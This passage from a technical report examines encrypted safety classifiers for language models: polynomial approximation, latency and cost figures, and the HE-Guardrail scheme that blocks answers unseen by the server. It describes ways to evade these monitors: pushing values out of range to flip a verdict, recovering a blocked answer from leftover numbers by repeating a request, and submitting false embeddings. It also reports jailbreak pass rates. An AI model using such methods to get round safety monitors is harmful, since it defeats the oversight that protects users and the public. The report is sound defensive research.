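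The server knows the weight matrices and can rearrange them in advance, but *Q* and *K* are both encrypted, so lining them up takes ciphertext rotations and every product needs relinearisation. When Fan and colleagues ran an older system's method on Llama-3-8B, rotations accounted for 3.9 of the 4.9 seconds spent on *QK*ᵀ.

The number of scores also grows with the square of the prompt's length. Llama-3-8B computes attention 32 times in parallel in each layer, and the scores for a 128-token prompt fill 16 ciphertexts per layer. Min and colleagues pad each prompt to 2,048 tokens, which raises the number to 4,096, or about half that if the server skips pairs in which a token would attend to a later one.

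Much of the research on encrypted transformers concerns packing, the choice of which number goes in which slot. A layout that suits one step can force the server to rearrange everything before the next. *MOAI* puts one feature of every token into each ciphertext, so a 4,096-number embedding is spread across 4,096 ciphertexts. The server can then apply a weight matrix without rotations, by multiplying each ciphertext by a weight and adding the results. This layout wastes slots on a single short prompt, but 16 prompts of 2,048 tokens each can share the same ciphertexts. *QK*ᵀ comes out arranged by diagonals, softmax keeps that arrangement, and multiplying by *V* restores the original layout.

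THOR, the older system in Fan and colleagues' test, arranges everything by diagonals. It was built for BERT, which is much smaller than Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, it needed 425,984 separately encoded pieces of weight matrix per layer, and preparing them took 28 of the 44 seconds spent on matrix multiplication. Fan and colleagues changed the layout so that several ciphertexts could share the same encoded weights, which cut preparation time in one layer from 30.3 seconds to 1.1.

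### Replacing functions with polynomials

The remaining steps involve functions that CKKS can't compute directly. To replace a function *f* on an interval *I*, designers look for the polynomial whose largest error is as small as possible. For polynomials of degree at most *d*, that error is

*E*(*d*) = min over *p* of ( max over *x* in *I* of |*f*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)| ).

This is the minimax approximation problem. The Remez algorithm, a standard procedure, finds a near-optimal polynomial of a given degree, and the designer raises the degree until the error is acceptable.

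The absolute value |*x*| is part of ReLU, a common activation function. Between −1 and 1, its best quadratic approximation is *x*² + 0.125, with a maximum error of 0.125. Between −10 and 10, the best is *x*²/10 + 1.25, with a maximum error of 1.25. Reducing that error to 0.125 takes a polynomial of about ten times the degree.

The reason is that squeezing the wide interval into the narrow one makes every bend in the function ten times as sharp, and only a polynomial of higher degree can follow sharper bends. Fan and colleagues give a general bound. If *h* is half the interval's width and *τ* the allowed error, a degree of

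*h* · (*C*/*τ*)^(1/*s*)

is enough, where *C* and *s* depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the width doubles this degree. Very smooth functions such as the exponential get by with less, though a wider interval still makes them harder to approximate.

Softmax needs exponentials and a division. Lim and colleagues describe approximating *e*ˣ as (1 + *x*/2ᵏ) raised to the power 2ᵏ, which takes only *k* squarings. With *k* = 7 and *x* = −2, this gives 0.133, while the correct value is 0.135. For division, the server can use Newton's method, starting from a guess *y* for 1/*a* and repeatedly replacing it with *y*(2 − *ay*). If *a* = 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next estimates are 0.24 and 0.2496, close to the correct 0.25. But a first guess of 0.2 works only if *a* is below 10. With *a* = 12, the next estimates are −0.08 and −0.24, and they keep getting worse.

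Fan and colleagues use a different method for softmax. They first shrink the scores so that a low-degree polynomial can handle the exponential, then undo the shrinking with the identity

Softmax(2*x*)ᵢ = Softmax(*x*)ᵢ² / Σⱼ Softmax(*x*)ⱼ².

For example, one round changes weights of 1/3 and 2/3 for two tokens to 1/5 and 4/5. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two rounds, and the last needs five. An ordinary program also subtracts the highest score before taking exponentials, to keep the numbers small. Finding the highest of many encrypted scores takes many comparisons, so Fan and colleagues instead subtract a fixed estimate taken from sample text.

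Normalisation is simpler because Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's numbers by their root mean square, so the server needs one inverse square root per token. Llama Guard also doesn't need the softmax that usually ends a language model, because Min and colleagues subtract the raw score for "unsafe" from the raw score for "safe". The prompt passes if the difference is positive.

### Keeping the numbers small

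A few numbers inside a language model are far larger than the rest. Designers usually apply one polynomial to every slot, so a single outlier forces them to widen the interval that the polynomial covers. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduced the outliers in Llama-2-7B without retraining it, using two techniques from ordinary language model research (*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*).

The first is a fixed prefix. Certain special tokens produce extreme values when the model meets them for the first time. Park and colleagues put such tokens in front of every prompt and compute their keys and values once, without encryption. The prefix is the same for everyone, so it reveals nothing about the user, and the encrypted tokens that follow stay in a narrower range:

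| Largest input to | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 39.2 | 32.8 |
| SiLU | 23.0 | 10.8 |
| RMSNorm | 2,244 | 7.7 |

The other technique deals with embedding positions whose values are large for almost every token. It applies an orthogonal rotation, which turns a vector without changing its length and is unrelated to rotating slots. For example, one such rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The designer builds the rotation and its inverse into the neighbouring weight matrices beforehand, so the model's answers stay the same and the server does no extra work. In one of the model's matrix multiplications, the largest output fell from 311 to 12.1 with the prefix alone, 14.9 with rotations alone, and 1.9 with both.

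Narrower ranges require fewer levels. Park and colleagues reduced the main part of softmax from 13 levels to 8, partly by using ranges measured on sample text instead of worst-case bounds.

### Comparing a score with a threshold

To block a prompt under encryption, the server needs a gate that is 1 if the score *p* is above the threshold *δ* and 0 if it is below. Min and colleagues compute it as

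*g* = (1 + sgn(*p* − *δ*)) / 2,

where sgn is the sign function, 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. They approximate it with the three polynomials described earlier, applied one after another.

For example, the designer can scale the margin *p* − *δ* to lie between −1 and 1. The server then repeatedly replaces this value, *x*, with (3*x* − *x*³)/2, which pushes positive numbers towards 1 and negative ones towards −1. If *x* starts at 0.1, it becomes 0.15, then 0.22, and reaches 0.998 after eight rounds. The gate is then 0.999, close enough to 1. If *x* starts at 0.01, it reaches only 0.25 after eight rounds, and the gate is 0.63, which is not a clear yes or no. More rounds would narrow the uncertain zone but never remove it, and each round uses two levels.

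The three polynomials that Min and colleagues use sharpen the result much faster, because together they act like one polynomial of degree 11,745. The number of multiplications grows roughly with the square root of the degree, so three low-degree polynomials need far fewer than a single polynomial of that degree. Scores very close to the threshold are still a problem, for instance in JBShield, which compares similarities between −1 and 1 with thresholds of 0.037 and 0.

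The problem seems rare in practice. Encrypted and unencrypted verdicts agreed on 99.7% of prompts, which leaves about a dozen disagreements per 4,000. Min and colleagues don't break these down, so some may have causes other than a close score.

### Prompts that fall outside the intervals

An input far outside the approximation interval is a greater danger than one close to the threshold. The quadratic that approximates |*x*| between −1 and 1 gives 100.125 at *x* = 10, where the right answer is 10. *Degree-Constrained Interval Optimization for Minimax Polynomial Approximation in Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) explains that minimax approximation limits the error only inside the chosen interval. The wrong number then goes to the next layer, where it can push that layer's inputs out of range. According to *A Simple Solution for Homomorphic Evaluation on Large Intervals* (2024), one such value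 can contaminate the entire computation.

The error can even reverse a safety classifier's verdict. In the simple comparison above, suppose the designer expected margins between −1 and 1, but a blatantly harmful prompt scores −2. The polynomial turns −2 into (−6 + 8)/2 = 1, every later round keeps it at 1, and the classifier lets the prompt through. Other polynomials fail at other inputs, but all of them eventually leave the range they were designed for.

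Designers choose the intervals by running the model on ordinary text. Fan and colleagues used WikiText-2, which comes from Wikipedia, and C4, a collection of web pages, and multiplied the largest values they saw by 1.2. They found similar ranges overall in the two collections, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that every input will stay within the intervals. A jailbreak may look nothing like Wikipedia, since it could contain strings of characters found by automated search or switch between languages.

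The server can't detect when an encrypted value gets too large during a run. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) explains that the model's dimensions, the packing and the lengths of the prompt and answer fix every operation before the run begins, regardless of the encrypted values. The encrypted program therefore continues where an ordinary program could check the value and stop.

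In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) measured how easily an attacker can exploit this in image classifiers. Their program makes small changes to a harmless image until some value inside the network leaves its interval. In one network trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the program ruined the output for about 47% of images.

The same attack may work on text, but this is so far an inference. Min and colleagues do not report how many values left their intervals, and none of their attacks aimed to push values out. It is somewhat reassuring that their encrypted Llama Guard let through only 3 of 100 prompts from GCG, an attack that adds odd-looking strings found by automated search. But GCG searches for strings that make a chatbot comply, and an attacker who knew the classifier's polynomials could instead search for strings that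 push values out of their intervals. Text is harder to adjust finely than an image because the attacker has to choose whole tokens. That protection disappears if the user's device does the embedding lookup, since a dishonest user could then encrypt any numbers, including ones that match no token.

The damage from an out-of-range prompt also depends on who reads the verdict. A bank that decrypts a score of nine billion will know that something went wrong and can block the prompt. If only the user has the key, nobody who wants to catch the error will see it. A classifier such as JBShield is partly protected because it reads the chatbot's internal state, and a prompt that corrupts that state will probably ruin the chatbot's answer too. Llama Guard is a separate model with its own intervals, so a prompt could break it and leave the chatbot working.

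Wider intervals reduce the risk but need higher-degree polynomials. The server can also reduce the risk by first applying a domain-extension polynomial, which pulls in larger values and leaves those already inside the interval almost unchanged. Because this is also a polynomial, it fails for values that are large enough. Kern and colleagues calculate intervals that no permitted input can exceed, with little increase in the size of the encrypted computation. Their method covers fully connected and convolutional layers, the kinds used in image networks. A transformer classifier would need similar guarantees for attention and normalisation.

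### Retraining a model or converting an existing one

The methods described so far imitate a finished model as closely as possible. When Fan and colleagues replaced the functions in Llama-3-8B with polynomials and ran the result without encryption, perplexity rose only from 12.67 to 12.79. A designer can instead change the model so that it contains fewer functions that need replacing, and then retrain it.

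Several groups have redesigned or replaced attention. *Power-Softmax* (2024) replaces the exponential in softmax with a power, which is already a polynomial, and performs about as well as standard transformers on several benchmarks. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, by Rho, Kim and colleagues, also modifies the transformer for use under encryption. *FESC*, by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), replaces attention with a state-space model, which reads the text in order and updates a running summary, so the computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length rather than its square. The system computes the functions that are hard to compute under encryption jointly with the user's device, which has to stay online.

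A less drastic option is to retrain a model only to keep its numbers small. *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) does this for image networks. Its training method first narrows the range of inputs to each activation function, then replaces each function with a polynomial designed for that range.

Removing a function can save more than its own running time. When Garimella and colleagues removed the activation function from GPT-2, they could also merge two matrices into one, which cut the time for that part of a layer from 14.9 seconds to 5.4 without raising perplexity further.

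After a safety classifier is converted, earlier test results still mostly apply, because the encrypted version nearly always gives the same verdict. A retrained classifier is a new model, so its developer has to test it against jailbreaks again. But classifiers are easier to retrain than chatbots. Meta trained the original Llama Guard on fewer than 14,000 examples, and a developer who is retraining anyway could include hostile prompts when setting the intervals. A small filter is therefore probably worth designing for encryption from the start, while conversion makes more sense for a classifier with billions of parameters, at least until someone has tested how well its polynomials withstand deliberate attack.

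## Measured latency, memory and cost, from small filters to 8-billion-parameter models

Encrypted classifiers take from two seconds to several hours to check one input. The time depends as much on the encryption scheme, the hardware and the length of the text as on the size of the model. Most published timings cover only the server's computation and leave out the work on the user's device, the network and the one-time upload of evaluation keys, so users would wait somewhat longer than the reported times.

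### Word lists under TFHE

The simplest filters look for forbidden words. Folkerts and Tsoutsos tested two of them in *Proteus*, using chat messages from the video game Dota 2 and a 24-core desktop computer. One filter looked for five words common in web links, such as "HTTP" and "WWW", to catch spam and phishing. The other looked for 169 swear words and hate-speech terms. In both cases the server transciphered the message, then compared its tokens with the list.

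The link filter took 1.87 seconds per token and the hate-speech filter took 10 seconds. At those rates, a ten-token message would take 19 seconds to check for links and 100 seconds to check for hate speech. A 1,024-token message, the length used in the tests, would take 32 minutes to check for links and almost three hours to check for hate speech.

Transciphering accounts for only part of this time, and comparing words takes the rest. Transciphering 512 bytes takes 128.7 seconds, or about half a second per token at two bytes per token. Sending TFHE ciphertexts directly would therefore save about a quarter of the time for the link filter and a twentieth for the hate-speech filter.

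TFHE is even slower with embeddings. In another test, Folkerts and Tsoutsos took 471.6 seconds, excluding transciphering, to compute the distance between two encrypted descriptions of a face, each a list of 256 numbers. A monitor that compared a prompt's embedding with that of a known jailbreak would do much the same calculation, so it would need almost eight minutes per jailbreak with embeddings of this length. CKKS can do the multiplications for several such comparisons in one step.

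TFHE has the advantage that the server's key material is only 26 megabytes per user, whereas the larger CKKS systems need tens of gigabytes. Proteus also tolerates delays better than a chatbot because its server stores the encrypted messages, checks them when it has spare computing capacity, and blocks only later downloads.

### Google's demonstrations with small neural networks

HEIR is an open-source Google compiler that converts trained models into programs for encrypted data. Google released four demonstrations in August 2026, including the Kitsune network-intrusion detector, which Kun announced. Kun (2026), in *updates on heir homomorphic encryption*, gives the running times for one input on a single processor thread:

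| Task | Model | Without encryption | With encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | Three-layer network | 0.5 ms | 2 s |
| Network intrusion | Group of autoencoders | – | 30 s |
| Recommendations | Recommender network | 10 ms | 5 min |
| Detecting a spoken trigger word | 10-layer convolutional network | – | 20 min |

The fraud detector is a good guide to what a small safety classifier would need. It takes 82 numbers describing a transaction, has about 19,000 weights, and returns one score for "fraud" and one for "not fraud". The input fits in a single ciphertext, and the network is shallow enough to run without bootstrapping. Encrypting the input took 19 milliseconds, and decrypting the result took less than one millisecond. The first layer took about 1.2 of the two seconds. The logistic classifier with 768 weights described earlier does far less arithmetic, so it should be faster.

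The two seconds don't include a gate, which would take longer and probably require a refresh.

The intrusion detector is the closest of the four to a security monitor. It uses an autoencoder, which compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests unusual traffic. At 30 seconds per input, the detector could raise an alarm after an attack had started, but it couldn't hold back suspicious traffic without a long delay.

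Kun reports that the recommender runs in about half a second on one GPU similar to Nvidia's H100, 600 times as fast as on the single thread. That is only 50 times as long as the unencrypted model takes on an ordinary processor. If a GPU made the intrusion detector 60 times as fast, it would also finish in half a second.

Memory is harder to reduce. The three larger demonstrations need 60 to 90 gibibytes (GiB, about 7% more than a gigabyte), and the biggest need about 40 GiB of evaluation keys for each secret key. Most of the key material is for bootstrapping. A model that avoids bootstrapping might need only 1 GiB in the best case, which is another reason to keep a filter shallow.

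### Models the size of BERT

BERT-Base has about 110 million parameters, thousands of times as many as the fraud detector. Running it on encrypted inputs takes minutes. For 128-token inputs, Fan and colleagues list 602 seconds for THOR on an Nvidia A100 and 141 seconds for *MOAI* on the newer H200. Lim and colleagues cite an average of 284 seconds for *MOAI*, twice as long, probably because of different hardware or a different way of counting. They cite about 100 seconds for Tricycle, the lowest of these figures.

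A 128-token input is roughly a paragraph long. Zhu and colleagues list the longest input for six transformer systems that use FHE alone. For five of them, including THOR, *MOAI* and another BERT system called Powerformer, it is 128 tokens. The sixth, AEGIS, reaches 2,048 tokens by spreading BERT-Base over four GPUs.

Zhu and colleagues' own system, FESC, is designed for long documents. It replaces attention and relies on help from the user's device. With FESC, a 12-layer model far smaller than Llama Guard took 77.3 minutes to process 2,048 tokens (a few pages of text) on one A100 and 36 minutes on four. Even on one GPU, it was faster than the published result for AEGIS on four. Its memory use peaked at 32.7 gigabytes.

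In *EncryptedLLM*, de Castro, Escudero and colleagues found that an encrypted pass through GPT-2, which is about as large as BERT-Base, was more than 200 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. The times for nearly all the systems above already include this gain, so it can't reduce them further.

### Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters

Fan and colleagues' system, Themis, ran Llama-3-8B on a 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds on a single H100. Memory use peaked at 58.9 GiB of the GPU's 80 gigabytes. The time covers all 32 layers of the model but not the tokenising, embedding lookup and encryption on the user's device. In a separate test, the user decrypted the expected next token in all three runs. The check of their settings showed that they fell short of full 128-bit security, and a version that reached it would probably be slower.

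Most of the improvement over earlier work comes from better packing. When Fan and colleagues adapted THOR's layout to the same model and GPU, it took 1,651.9 seconds. Both versions are far too slow for a chatbot, but the comparison shows how much time software changes alone can save.

Park and colleagues processed a 4,096-token input with Llama-2-7B in 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. Only the last 128 tokens were encrypted. This resembles a Llama Guard prompt, which combines public instructions with a private message, so of the academic results, this one is the closest to what a safety classifier would have to do. However, a message longer than a paragraph would exceed the 128 encrypted tokens.

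Parameter count is a poor guide to running time. Llama-3-8B is about 70 times as large as BERT-Base, but with THOR's layout it took less than three times as long to run, partly because it ran on a faster GPU. Fan and colleagues warn against calculating speedups across different models and hardware. Still, the running times differ enough to show that an old implementation of a small model can be slower than a recent implementation of a large one.

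### Bel-0

The fastest of these systems is Bel-0, a research preview that the encryption company Belfort released on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts using eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, says that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and generates text more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the speed as 1.7 tokens per second.

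A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. The system keeps no history, so each conversation is one question and one answer. A longer context would require splitting the prompt over several ciphertexts, changing the encrypted attention to work across them, and adjusting the precision of the calculations.

Network traffic is light. A request adds about half a megabyte, nearly all of it the encrypted prompt, and a 100-token answer raises the total to about 1.4 megabytes. On a connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, sending the prompt takes about a fifth of a second.

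The evaluation keys are much larger, at about 45 gigabytes for each secret key. To avoid storing a set for every visitor, Belfort gives all users of the preview the same secret key and publishes the seed that generates it. Anyone who intercepts a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, and the company says the preview is suitable only for test data. Testers have run the system with their own keys, so the shared key is a convenience rather than a technical requirement.

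The table compares Bel-0 with the other systems. The last column gives the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs, a rough measure of how much GPU time each prompt uses.

| System | Model | Encrypted tokens | Hardware | Time | GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-Base | 128 | 1 A100 | 602 s | 602 |
| *MOAI* | BERT-Base | 128 | 1 H200 | 141 s | 141 |
| FESC | 12-layer Mamba | 2,048 | 1 A100 | 4,638 s | 4,638 |
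| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 128 of 4,096 | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s | 680 |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366 s | 366 |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 128 | 8 B200 | Within 5 s | Up to 40 |

Bel-0 is about 70 times as fast as Themis, but it runs on eight B200 GPUs, while Themis runs on one H100, an older and slower chip. Bel-0 needs about a ninth of the GPU time per prompt, which is still a large improvement within one year. In September 2026, Kun wrote that models with billions of parameters were still out of reach for practical applications and that encrypted language models took seconds per token even with eight GPUs. Bel-0 now takes about 0.6 seconds per token.

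Belfort, its maker, recommends it for work where privacy matters more than speed, such as classifying documents or summarising records overnight.

### Why a classifier can ignore generation speed

At 1.7 tokens per second, Bel-0 takes almost another minute after the first token to finish a 100-token answer. Llama Guard's score is available as soon as prefill ends, so it doesn't need to generate the rest of the answer.

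The relevant latency for a classifier is therefore the time to first token, which is at most five seconds for Bel-0. One version of Llama Guard 3 is built on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bel-0 runs, so running it encrypted with the same software and hardware should take about as long for a prompt of the same length. It might be slightly faster, because the server needs scores only for "safe" and "unsafe", not for the whole vocabulary.

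Llama Guard's instructions complicate this estimate. Their list of categories is much longer than 128 tokens, so it would not fit in Bel-0 today. A server could process the instructions in plaintext, as Park and colleagues do with the public part of their prompts, but each encrypted token would then also have to attend to all of the public ones, which adds work to every layer. A company could instead train a version of the classifier that has learned the categories and doesn't need the list.

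Generation speed would matter again if the classifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Writing 100 tokens of reasoning would take about a minute on Bel-0.

### What a check costs

Bel-0 handles one request at a time. If each check takes five seconds, one server with eight B200s can perform 12 checks a minute, or 17,280 a day. A service with a million prompts a day would need 58 such servers running continuously, and more to handle busy hours.

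If a B200 rents for $5 an hour, 40 GPU-seconds cost about 5.6 cents, and checking a million prompts costs about $56,000. An unencrypted language model of the same size, used as a classifier, performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about two trillion for 128 tokens. A data-centre GPU can do that in something like 10 milliseconds. By this rough estimate, the encrypted check uses about 4,000 times as much GPU time, which happens to match the slowdown that Kun measured for the fraud detector.

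Belfort estimates that sharing one B200 among several users could reduce the cost to one dollar per 2,800 tokens, or about 3.6 cents for a 100-token answer. This figure doesn't translate directly into a price per safety check, because a classifier mostly processes the prompt and generates almost nothing. The company plans to serve several users at once in 2027, and hopes that by 2029 dedicated hardware will make using encrypted models cheaper than running a model in-house.

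Evaluation keys require upload time and storage that unencrypted systems don't need. Uploading 45 gigabytes takes an hour at 100 megabits per second, though each user has to do it only once. For a service with a million users, storing 40 GiB of keys per user would take about 2,150 hard drives of 20 terabytes, which would cost almost $1.1 million at Kun's price of $500 each. Kun's own estimate of 512 drives, at a total of about $250,000, is too low.

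Moving the keys may be a worse problem than storing them. Kun calculates that loading 40 GiB from disk into a GPU takes hundreds of milliseconds, about as long as the recommender's entire encrypted computation. While the GPU loads one user's keys, it can't serve anyone else. Kun therefore looks only for applications with few simultaneous users.

When a company encrypts all its employees' prompts under one key, the vendor avoids most of the key storage and loading, because it stores a single set of evaluation keys for the whole company and can leave it in GPU memory all day. A public chatbot in which every user holds their own key has to store and load a separate set for each user.

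### How long a live filter may take

Cloudflare's two-second limit is the best available benchmark for a live filter, though it is a maximum and the typical check is presumably much quicker. Radwan and Deschamps explain that the system runs its checks at the same time, so the delay depends on the slowest one, up to the limit. If Cloudflare added an encrypted classifier that took five seconds, every request would wait the full two seconds, and the result would still come too late to affect the decision.

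Users are also getting used to quick answers. *Streaming TTFT Benchmark* (Ganglani, 2026) measured 290 milliseconds from sending a prompt to receiving the first word from Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's leading models. A five-second check before each prompt would make the user wait about 18 times as long for the first word.

If the chatbot works on plaintext, it can start answering while a separate monitor checks the encrypted copy, and stop if the verdict is "unsafe". This hides the delay from honest users, but it also lets a dishonest user see the first few seconds of a harmful answer, which may be several hundred words at today's speeds. An agent that can send emails or run programs may cause harm within those few seconds.

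### Coding agents and other long prompts

Agents also make the length problem much worse. Bel-0 accepts 128 tokens, while a single request from a coding agent can run to tens of thousands because it typically includes the agent's instructions, parts of several files and the output of earlier commands.

A request of 12,800 tokens would be 100 times Bel-0's limit. The matrix multiplications and activation functions grow in proportion to the length, so they would take about 100 times as much work. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the length, so that part would take about 10,000 times as much. Even if all the work grew only in proportion to the length, Bel-0's five seconds would become more than eight minutes.

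Successive requests from an agent mostly repeat the same text, so an ordinary server saves time by keeping the keys and values it has already computed. A server working on encrypted data can do this too, but it needs much more memory. Llama 3.1 8B keeps 65,536 numbers per token across its 32 layers, which fill two ciphertexts of 32,768 slots each. Even at a very low level, where each ciphertext takes two megabytes, this is about four megabytes per token, compared with about 0.13 megabytes in an ordinary 16-bit format. A history of 20,000 tokens would fill the 80 gigabytes of an H100.

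For now, an encrypted classifier of Llama Guard's size can't process all of a coding agent's input. A monitor could check less text by looking only at the newest part of each request, such as the user's latest instruction, but it might miss an attack hidden in a file or spread over several messages.

### Which classifiers are fast enough today

A linear classifier or a small neural network that works on an embedding can already filter live traffic. The fraud detector takes two seconds on one processor thread, and a server could use more threads or a GPU. Somebody has to compute the embedding before encryption, which works well for a bank whose gateway already handles the plaintext, but less well for a public chatbot, where a hostile user controls the device and could submit a false embedding.

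Networks about as demanding as Google's recommender are also fast enough if the server has a GPU, since half a second leaves time to send the prompt and return the verdict. Memory and evaluation keys then limit the number of users more than speed does. Keyword filters in TFHE are too slow for anything but very short messages, even though their task is much simpler.

Published timings for BERT-size classifiers start at about 100 seconds, which is too slow for live filtering, but Bel-0 suggests that they could run much faster. BERT-Base has 12 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so even if each of BERT's much smaller layers took as long as one of Llama's, a 128-token prompt would take about 1.9 seconds on the same eight GPUs. That would just meet Cloudflare's limit, excluding network time. Although this figure is extrapolated, not measured, it makes a BERT-size classifier the most promising next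 step for live filtering.

An 8-billion-parameter classifier could check a paragraph in about five seconds. That is too slow for ordinary chat, though some users might accept the wait for an occasional, highly sensitive question, such as one about a patient or a lawsuit. The hardware for even a moderately busy service would cost more than most companies would pay for a filter.

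## Blocking an answer without learning that it was blocked

HE-Guardrail, which Min and colleagues published in September 2026, lets a server refuse a harmful request without anyone at the company finding out. The chatbot answers the request and a safety classifier checks it, both under encryption. The server then merges the two results into one ciphertext, which the user decrypts to get either the answer or a refusal. For single prompts, this works about as well as the same classifier does on readable text. But companies also use verdicts to ban accounts, correct mistakes and investigate organised misuse, and they can't do any of that with a verdict they can't read.

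### What the server and the user may do

The server has the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the classifiers, and only the user has the secret key. Min and colleagues assume a semi-honest server.

Schemes that block an answer without revealing the block to the server are designed for a less trusted user than most research on encrypted models is. The user's device is assumed to follow the encryption protocol, but the user may encrypt any prompt, including a jailbreak. After a refusal, the user may also search the decrypted numbers for traces of the blocked answer.

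### The gate

The server compares each classifier's encrypted score *p* with a threshold *δ*, using a polynomial in place of the sign function. The resulting gate is close to 1 for an acceptable prompt and close to 0 for a harmful one:

*g* = (1 + sgn(*p* − *δ*)) / 2.

The chatbot's answer is a series of tokens, each of them an encrypted one-hot vector *Y* with its single 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary. The server also has a refusal ready, such as "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request", and *R* is the one-hot vector for the refusal's token at the same point in the text. The refusal is shorter than the 200 tokens that the server generates for every request, so end-of-text tokens fill the remaining places. For each token, the server computes

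*Z* = *gY* + (1 − *g*)*R* + *ε*,

where *ε* is a small amount of noise. If *g* is 1, the refusal disappears and the user gets *Y*. If *g* is 0, the answer disappears and the user gets *R*.

The server does the same arithmetic whether or not the answer is blocked, so it can't tell which happened. It also feeds *Y*, not *Z*, back into the chatbot to produce the next token. The chatbot therefore generates the whole harmful answer even when the user will never see it.

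A filter that reads unencrypted prompts can avoid spending GPU time on answers that will be blocked. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared guardrails on readable text and found that most classifiers that check the prompt first add almost no delay. Some reduce the average response time, because the server can stop the chatbot as soon as it detects a harmful prompt. Under encryption, the server can't tell which prompts were refused, so it spends as much GPU time on them as on accepted ones.

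### Why the refusal needs noise

The polynomial only approximates the sign function, so a blocked prompt may leave the gate at, say, 0.01 instead of 0. Min and colleagues show why this matters with a vocabulary of four tokens. The chatbot has chosen the first token, so *Y* is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the refusal calls for the fourth, so *R* is (0, 0, 0, 1). Without noise, the user decrypts

0.01 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.99 × (0, 0, 0, 1) = (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99).

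Chat software picks the largest number, so it displays the refusal. But a user who looks at the raw numbers sees the 0.01 in the first position and knows which token the chatbot chose. The user could recover the entire answer by doing this for every token.

The noise is *ε* = (1 − *g*)*ξ*, where *ξ* is a list of small random numbers that the server generates anew for each token and keeps secret. If *ξ* is (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), the user decrypts roughly (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The refusal still has the largest number, and the noise hides the 0.01. The factor 1 − *g* switches the noise off for accepted prompts.

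This protection is weaker for borderline prompts. If the gate comes out at 0.2, the same noise gives (0.30, −0.06, 0.12, 0.76). The user sees a refusal, but the chatbot's token stands out in the raw numbers. A real vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so noise alone would produce some values as large as 0.30. A user could average out the noise by sending the same prompt several times, provided the chatbot gives the same answer each time.

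By a rough calculation with noise of about 0.1, about six repetitions would expose a gate of 0.2, and about 2,500 would expose a gate of 0.01. At 100 seconds per token, 2,500 answers of 200 tokens would take more than a year and a half, so for now encrypted chatbots are too slow for repetition to expose the smaller leftovers in practice. Min and colleagues don't report how large the leftovers were in their tests or how much noise is enough. Anyone building a faster system would need those figures, or a limit on how many requests each user can make.

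### Three classifiers

Min and colleagues tested three existing classifiers under encryption. Llama Guard 3, the 8-billion-parameter version, reads its own copy of the prompt.

JBShield looks at the chatbot's internal state instead. In advance, the server runs sample prompts through the chatbot without encryption and works out two directions: one that leads from harmless prompts to harmful ones, and one that leads from harmful prompts to jailbreaks. For a new prompt, it takes the 4,096 numbers that represent the last token after the chatbot's final layer. It subtracts a reference point for harmless prompts and measures how well the result *c* lines up with the "harmful" direction *s*:

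similarity = (*c* · *s*) / (|*c*| |*s*|).

JBShield then does the same with a reference point for harmful prompts and the "jailbreak" direction. It blocks the prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds. The original method also runs a matrix decomposition on each new prompt, which would be slow under encryption. For a single prompt, the decomposition just returns *c* scaled to length 1, so Min and colleagues left it out.

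GradSafe also uses the chatbot's internals, but less directly. It pairs the prompt with a fixed reply that agrees to help, then calculates gradients, which describe how each of the chatbot's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. In certain parts of the model, harmful prompts produce gradients that point in similar directions. The server identifies those parts in advance, measures how similar each new prompt's gradients are to those of harmful prompts, and blocks the prompt if the average similarity exceeds 0.25.

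Calculating gradients requires a backward pass through all the chatbot's layers under encryption. GradSafe never changes the weights, so they can stay in plaintext, and the multiplications take much less computation than in encrypted training. The backward pass can also reuse results from the forward pass. For example, the server doesn't have to compute new exponentials for softmax.

The classifiers differ greatly in how much GPU memory they add. JBShield needs about 5 GiB because it works with a single list of numbers per prompt. GradSafe needs about 110 GiB for stored intermediate results, even though it discards each gradient right after comparing it. A separate copy of Llama Guard needs about 140 GiB, nearly all of a second H200 GPU.

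### Running the classifier in the chatbot's ciphertexts

Llama Guard can avoid the extra memory by sharing ciphertexts with the chatbot. The system uses the packing from *MOAI*, which fits 16 prompts side by side. In each ciphertext, the first 16 slots hold the first token of each prompt, the next 16 hold the second token, and so on.

*MOAI* multiplies all 16 by the same weight. Min and colleagues instead multiply the chatbot's copy of a prompt by the chatbot's weight and Llama Guard's copy by Llama Guard's weight, both in a single operation. This is simpler because the two models have the same dimensions.

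Sharing halves the number of requests that fit. This matters for a company that sends many prompts under one key, but much less for an individual with a single prompt, because 15 of the 16 places would be empty anyway.

### How many attacks got through

The encrypted classifiers gave the same decision as the unencrypted ones for 99.7% of prompts, so the results below mostly reflect the classifiers rather than the encryption. Min and colleagues used 2,215 attacks from six published test sets, and a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer and got it past the classifier.

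| Test set | Attacks | No classifier | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP | 1,000 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| GCG | 100 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
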